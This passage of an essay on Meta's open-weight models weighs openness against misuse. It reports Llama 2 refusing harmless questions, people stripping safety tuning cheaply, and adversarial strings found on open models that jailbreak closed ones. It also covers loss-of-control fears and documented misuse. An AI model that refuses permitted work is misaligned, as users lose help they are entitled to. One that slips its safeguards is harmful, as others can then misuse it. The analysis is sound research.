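Zuckerberg made his fullest case in July 2024, in the essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, which accompanied Llama 3.1. He complained that Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build for phones, and he didn't want another company to have that power over AI. He added that Meta could afford to give models away because its business didn't depend on selling access to them. el_nahual had written something very similar a year earlier.

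It is unclear whether one Hacker News exchange about Meta's openness was a response to that essay, because the available copy lacks dates and usernames. One user gave Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, much of the credit for pressing Zuckerberg to keep the company's work open. Another replied that Meta kept things open "(for now)" because openness suited its business. A third found this reassuring, reasoning that a company acting against its own interests would soon change course.

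Meta's conditions also changed with its interests. In November 2024 it let American national-security agencies and their contractors use Llama, although its policy still barred military uses for others. Fortune (2024) interpreted the announcement partly as an attempt to make Meta's version of open-source AI the accepted one. The exception also illustrates OSI's complaint about restrictions on use, because Meta could decide whose military work was acceptable.

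By 2026 Meta was no longer releasing the weights of its strongest models. In August it published Muse Glimmer, a group of models for laptops, and promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, described Spark 1.2 as Meta's most advanced model on the market. On 12 October, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced "our most capable models", which developers could use through Meta's servers. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that Meta released the Spark 1.2 weights three days later, when the model was no longer its best. Meta wants to keep Wonder proprietary, according to Kitson (2026) in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

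The released version, Muse Spark Open, has 816 billion parameters and still comes with conditions. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) mentions "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use it for free. *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) treated the release as a change of direction, since Meta had previously kept Spark closed. The user who predicted in June 2023 that the terms would change was partly right, because new models brought new terms, but developers could keep using the old models under the old licence. Meta also called Spark an "open-weight" model, which is the accurate term, although Zuckerberg still wrote of open source in his essay that August.

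In the Llama 2 thread, gauravphoenix asked why Facebook didn't sell access to its model and compete with OpenAI directly. whimsicalism answered that Facebook would rather turn language models into a commodity than become one more company selling them. Meta now has its own service for developers, so it could lose customers by giving away Wonder, unlike when it gave away Llama 2.

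## Whether open weights make AI safer or easier to misuse

Meta trained the chat versions of Llama 2 to refuse dangerous requests, and in the July 2023 thread Hacker News users soon complained that they refused harmless ones too. Commenters called this a question of safety, but they used that word for three different aims:

- preventing misuse, which is harm that people do with a model, such as fraud
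- preventing loss of control, in which an AI system acts against people and nobody can stop it
- keeping a chatbot from offending anyone, which mainly protects the company that runs it

In May, ekj (2023), a user of the Linux news site LWN, had drawn part of this distinction in *Much ado about censored*, separating the risk of runaway self-improvement from ChatGPT's refusal to write about subjects that might upset shareholders. ekj thought good open models would limit such refusals because annoyed users would switch.

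### Lectures from Llama 2

The user lpolovets asked Llama 2 which "non-investor roles" were most common at early-stage venture capital firms. Instead of answering, the model replied that the phrase might marginalise people because of their investment decisions, and suggested a more inclusive wording. Another user, amilios, asked the same question and got an ordinary list of jobs.

amilios put the difference down to random sampling, the element of chance in choosing each token. If the first few tokens happen to begin a warning, the model tends to carry on with the warning. If they begin an answer, it tends to carry on answering. When lpolovets tried again, the model objected to the phrase and then answered anyway.

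Chance wasn't the only cause. After opening with a greeting, makomk asked the model about SO(3), the mathematical name for the rotations of three-dimensional space. The model explained it, slightly wrongly, and then called the name disrespectful. The same question at the start of a session caused no trouble. Patrick_Devine, who was helping to develop the program makomk used, told another user that the program's prompt was finicky and that his team had been changing it because of strange answers.

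Meta also came to blame false refusals on its sample code, which began every conversation with instructions to be safe and respectful. On 7 August, Meta removed those instructions as the default to reduce such refusals. *XSTest* (2024), by Paul Röttger and colleagues, measured the problem with 250 safe questions that sounded dangerous, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. With Meta's original instructions, Llama 2 refused 38% of them outright.

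These refusals protected nobody, and open weights gave users a way around them. The base models had no safety tuning, and brucethemoose2 expected better fine-tuned versions within about two weeks. But people with the weights can also remove safety tuning that does prevent harm. In October 2023, a group including the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish reported doing this to Llama 2 for less than $200.

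### What outsiders can learn from the weights

Few people in the Llama 2 thread discussed serious misuse, and extinction hardly came up. Hacker News users had argued about both more fully in late March, in a thread separate from those about the leak. In *We need to push the notion that only open-source LLMs can be “safe”*, meghan_rain wanted people to redefine safety as openness to put OpenAI, which talked about safety a great deal, in a difficult position. Other users offered reasons to support this slogan.

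One argument that open models are safer was that outsiders could inspect them. In meghan_rain's thread, teucris compared AI to cryptography, where experts publish their methods so that anyone can look for weaknesses. sergeen expected the community to find biases and safety problems by examining a model's code. JohnFen correctly objected that the code mattered less than the training. The weights are more useful to inspect than the code, but nobody can read billions of numbers as a programmer reads a program. With the weights, researchers can measure the activity inside a model while it runs, which they can't do through a chat window.

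In early March, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan answered questions from a colleague, Matthew Salganik, below their post *The LLaMA is out of the bag* (2023). He asked why researchers couldn't work through a company's servers, where the company could monitor them and cut off access. They replied that some questions require the weights, including whether language models build an internal model of the world and certain questions about bias and safety.

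Later research supports them, though it also shows a risk. In July 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used open models, including Vicuna, to find strings of text that made chatbots comply with harmful requests. Many of these strings also worked on ChatGPT and Google's Bard, whose weights the researchers didn't have. They found a weakness in closed models by studying open ones, and an attacker could do the same.

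### Why a model isn't like other open-source software

Supporters of open weights often compare open models to open-source software. When somebody finds a flaw in an open-source program, a volunteer can write a fix for everyone to install. Some people never update, but most want to, because the flaw puts them at risk.

To correct a flaw, a model's developer usually has to train the model further and publish new weights, rather than change a few lines of code. The old weights remain on other people's disks, and whether users replace them depends on whom the flaw hurts. People tired of Llama 2's needless refusals would gladly download a better version, so the comparison with software works quite well for over-refusal. But someone using a model for fraud has no reason to install a version that refuses to help.

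The developer's last good chance to fix a model is therefore before release. Meta held back the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2 for more testing, which puzzled swyx because the smaller and larger versions had passed. swyx then found that Meta's paper showed roughly twice as many safety violations for the 34-billion model. DebtDeflation instead suspected a commercial motive, since that size was about the largest a gamer's graphics card could run, and without it people might pay to use the 70-billion version on Microsoft's servers. The test results make Meta's explanation more believable but don't rule out a commercial motive.

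### Who should have the power

A better argument for openness concerns who controls AI. In the March thread, chatmasta saw two dangers: AI could give more power to the people in charge of it, or it could gain more power itself. chatmasta argued that anyone who mainly feared the people should oppose regulation and let the technology spread, while anyone who mainly feared the AI had to support an authoritarian world government that could stamp out research. tpoacher called this a false choice, because governments could regulate commercial AI while encouraging academic and open-source work. danaris agreed and added that regulation needn't mean regulatory capture.

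danaris still thought that the real choice was between unrestricted models for everyone and unrestricted models for big corporations alone. SuoDuanDao applied a similar thought to persuasion. If machines were going to become very convincing, it would be better for eight billion people to have them than for one party to have them, because people could then answer each other. This is plausible for propaganda. It is less plausible for fraud, since a pensioner who gets a call in her grandson's cloned voice is no safer for being able to clone voices herself. JohnFen made the general point that letting everyone attack everyone else doesn't reduce the danger.

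The best reply to SuoDuanDao came from idopmstuff, who compared AI to nuclear weapons. Deterrence works, idopmstuff argued, because the few governments that have such weapons don't want to be destroyed. If everybody had them, one person who didn't care about being destroyed could use them. If AI became a world-ending technology, idopmstuff therefore preferred to leave it with rich companies that had a lot to lose. SuoDuanDao answered that, unlike a missile, which overwhelms a defence, a lie has to get past somebody's judgement. That is a good answer for the chatbots of 2023, but not for a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon.

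Well-known supporters of open models also made the argument about power. In April, Willison (2023) wrote in *Thoughts on AI safety* that he didn't want a few giant companies to control a technology that had made him much more productive. But he found most of the critics' arguments correct and asked, "What if I'm wrong?" In June, Schneier and Waldo (2023), in *Open-Source LLMs*, welcomed the spread of control but accepted that some people would use open models for disinformation and abuse. Mark Zuckerberg went further in a July 2024 essay, predicting in a passage reproduced by LWN that open-source AI would be safer than the alternatives and would keep power out of the hands of a few companies.

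Open weights weaken companies' control over how their models are used, but they do much less to help others make new models, which is expensive. Users of Llama depended on Meta's willingness to publish the next version.

### The off switch

Loss of control got less attention, although meghan_rain had called closed models an existential risk to humanity. doitLP feared that very capable AI could end civilisation before anyone learned to control it, and thought openness would let the public see what was coming. Shindi thought release made things worse, because someone might discover a dangerous ability in a model years after its publication, when there would be "no off switch". Shindi added that a language model can't be arrested like a person or fined like a company.

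JohnFen replied that there was no off switch, whether models were open or not. That was true of LLaMA by then, but OpenAI could still turn off GPT-4, so Shindi was right that release removes an option. Whether the research that open weights allow is worth that loss depends on how capable the model is, and neither user proposed a capability limit.

The question also came up on LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is a main subject. The discussion *LLaMA leak and whistleblowing in pre-AGI era* asked whether the leak was good or bad for humanity and whether the field needed its own Edward Snowdens.

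### The predictions of spam and fraud

After the leak, Ladish told his Twitter followers to expect "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts" and said open-sourcing such models was a terrible idea. CyberScoop reported that the leak made misuse more likely. In the March thread, PaulHoule expected people who could modify a model to remove its limits first. motoxpro listed cloned voices, fake videos of politicians and blackmail with faked pornography, and predicted that Americans' losses to scams, $8.8 billion the year before, would rise.

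Kapoor and Narayanan doubted that there would be a wave of misuse. People had been able to download GPT-J, a slightly weaker model, for years, and the two knew of no documented malicious use outside a research study. They doubted that such use had gone unreported, since plenty of less sinister misuse had made the news. Students had cheated on homework, and the technology site CNET had published investment advice full of errors. They argued that lies were already easy to produce and that a spammer's main difficulty was finding people who would fall for them.

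They had to correct part of this. They had cited a theory that Nigerian scammers write implausible emails on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. Jenna Burrell, who had done years of research in Nigeria, told them the evidence there didn't support the theory, and they advised readers not to rely on it. They also added a report that criminals were trying to write malware with ChatGPT, and said it would count against open models if they led to more such misuse than ChatGPT did.

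Salganik asked Kapoor and Narayanan whether malicious users might be harder to catch than others, noting that biologists adjust their counts because some animals are harder to spot. They replied that software for detecting machine-written text, though unreliable on a single message, worked much better on a large collection. But somebody has to collect the messages first, and scammers mostly write to their victims in private, so the lack of documented cases was weaker evidence than Kapoor and Narayanan believed.

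The early known abuse of LLaMA mostly involved offensive output. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a chatbot nicknamed BasedGPT that users had prompted to produce hate speech.

### What people have done with open models since

By 2025 there were clear cases of malicious use. In September, the security firm Recorded Future reported that CopyCop, a Russian propaganda network, was running modified versions of Llama 3 on its own servers to write articles for its fake news sites. Two months later, Google described malware that Russian military hackers had used against Ukraine. The malware got its commands from Qwen, an open-weight model made by Alibaba. But the hackers reached Qwen through Hugging Face's servers, so a host could have cut them off.

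The clearest harm has come from image models, which Hacker News users rarely mentioned in these threads. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), by Will Hawkins and colleagues at Oxford, found nearly 35,000 downloadable model variants for making fake pictures of particular people. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times, and 96% of the variants depicted women. Many were LoRA files, which people had also made for LLaMA. motoxpro's worry about faked pornography has proved more accurate than almost any other prediction in the thread.

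The evidence on phishing is less clear. In 2024 Fredrik Heiding and colleagues sent phishing emails to 101 volunteers. Fully automated emails got 54% of recipients to click the link, the same share as emails by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary spam. So AI can write the personalised phishing that Ladish warned about, but the researchers used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both closed models. Americans' reported fraud losses rose, as motoxpro had predicted, reaching $12.5 billion in 2024, but that figure doesn't show how much of the increase involved AI, let alone open models.

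Criminals and spies have used closed models for serious attacks too. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about thirty organisations. Anthropic noticed and banned the accounts. Nobody can monitor a model that someone runs at home, so the published cases probably understate the misuse of open models more than that of closed ones.

The second International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio and more than 100 other experts published in February 2026, found that people were using AI for scams, blackmail and sexual images made without consent, but that there was little systematic data on how often this happened. It described real benefits of open-weight models, especially for people with few resources, but warned that their misuse was harder to prevent and trace.

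### Marginal risk

A crime committed with an open model doesn't show that releasing the model made the crime possible, because the criminal might have managed just as well with a closed model, a search engine or a template. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed measuring marginal risk, the harm a released model adds beyond what existing tools allow. An analyst has to identify a particular threat, work out how large it would be without open models and what defences exist, and look for evidence of what open models add. The analyst also has to assess how easily people could defend against the added risk and state the remaining uncertainties.

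The answer depends on the threat. "On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" rates the marginal risk as low for software that finds security flaws automatically, partly because defenders can use the same software. For sexual images made without consent, it rates the marginal risk as considerable and the defences as poor. It also finds that most earlier studies of misuse skipped steps needed to assess marginal risk, so they couldn't settle the question for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

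The NTIA used the same idea when it advised the US government not to restrict open models yet. That advice was reasonable for the models of 2024, but the comparison changes as models improve. If a closed model can help a novice with dangerous biology and its maker blocks such requests, releasing an equally capable open model without lasting safeguards adds a lot of risk.

OpenAI faced this problem when it published its own open-weight models, gpt-oss, in August 2025. Before the release, Eric Wallace and colleagues at the company fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. It still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company didn't rate as high-risk in either field, but it was slightly better at biology than other open models. That is a sensible test for one release, but if each new open model may be slightly more dangerous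 than the last, the small increases can add up to a large one that nobody has assessed.

### Safeguards that survive release

Several groups have tried to build protections that people can't remove after downloading a model. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues (2024) retested some early ones and found that slight changes to the test could make them fail.

Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model has worked better than training the model to withhold it. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered texts about dangerous biology out of the training data for models of 6.9 billion parameters. The models did about as well as unfiltered ones on other subjects. They also resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge by training them on up to 300 million more tokens. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and the researchers recommended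 combining filtering with other defences.

Filtering suits threats that depend on rare knowledge. It does little about the scams Ladish warned of, because a phishing email takes only fluent prose and a few facts about the recipient. Removing a model's ability to write one would also remove its ability to write an ordinary business letter.
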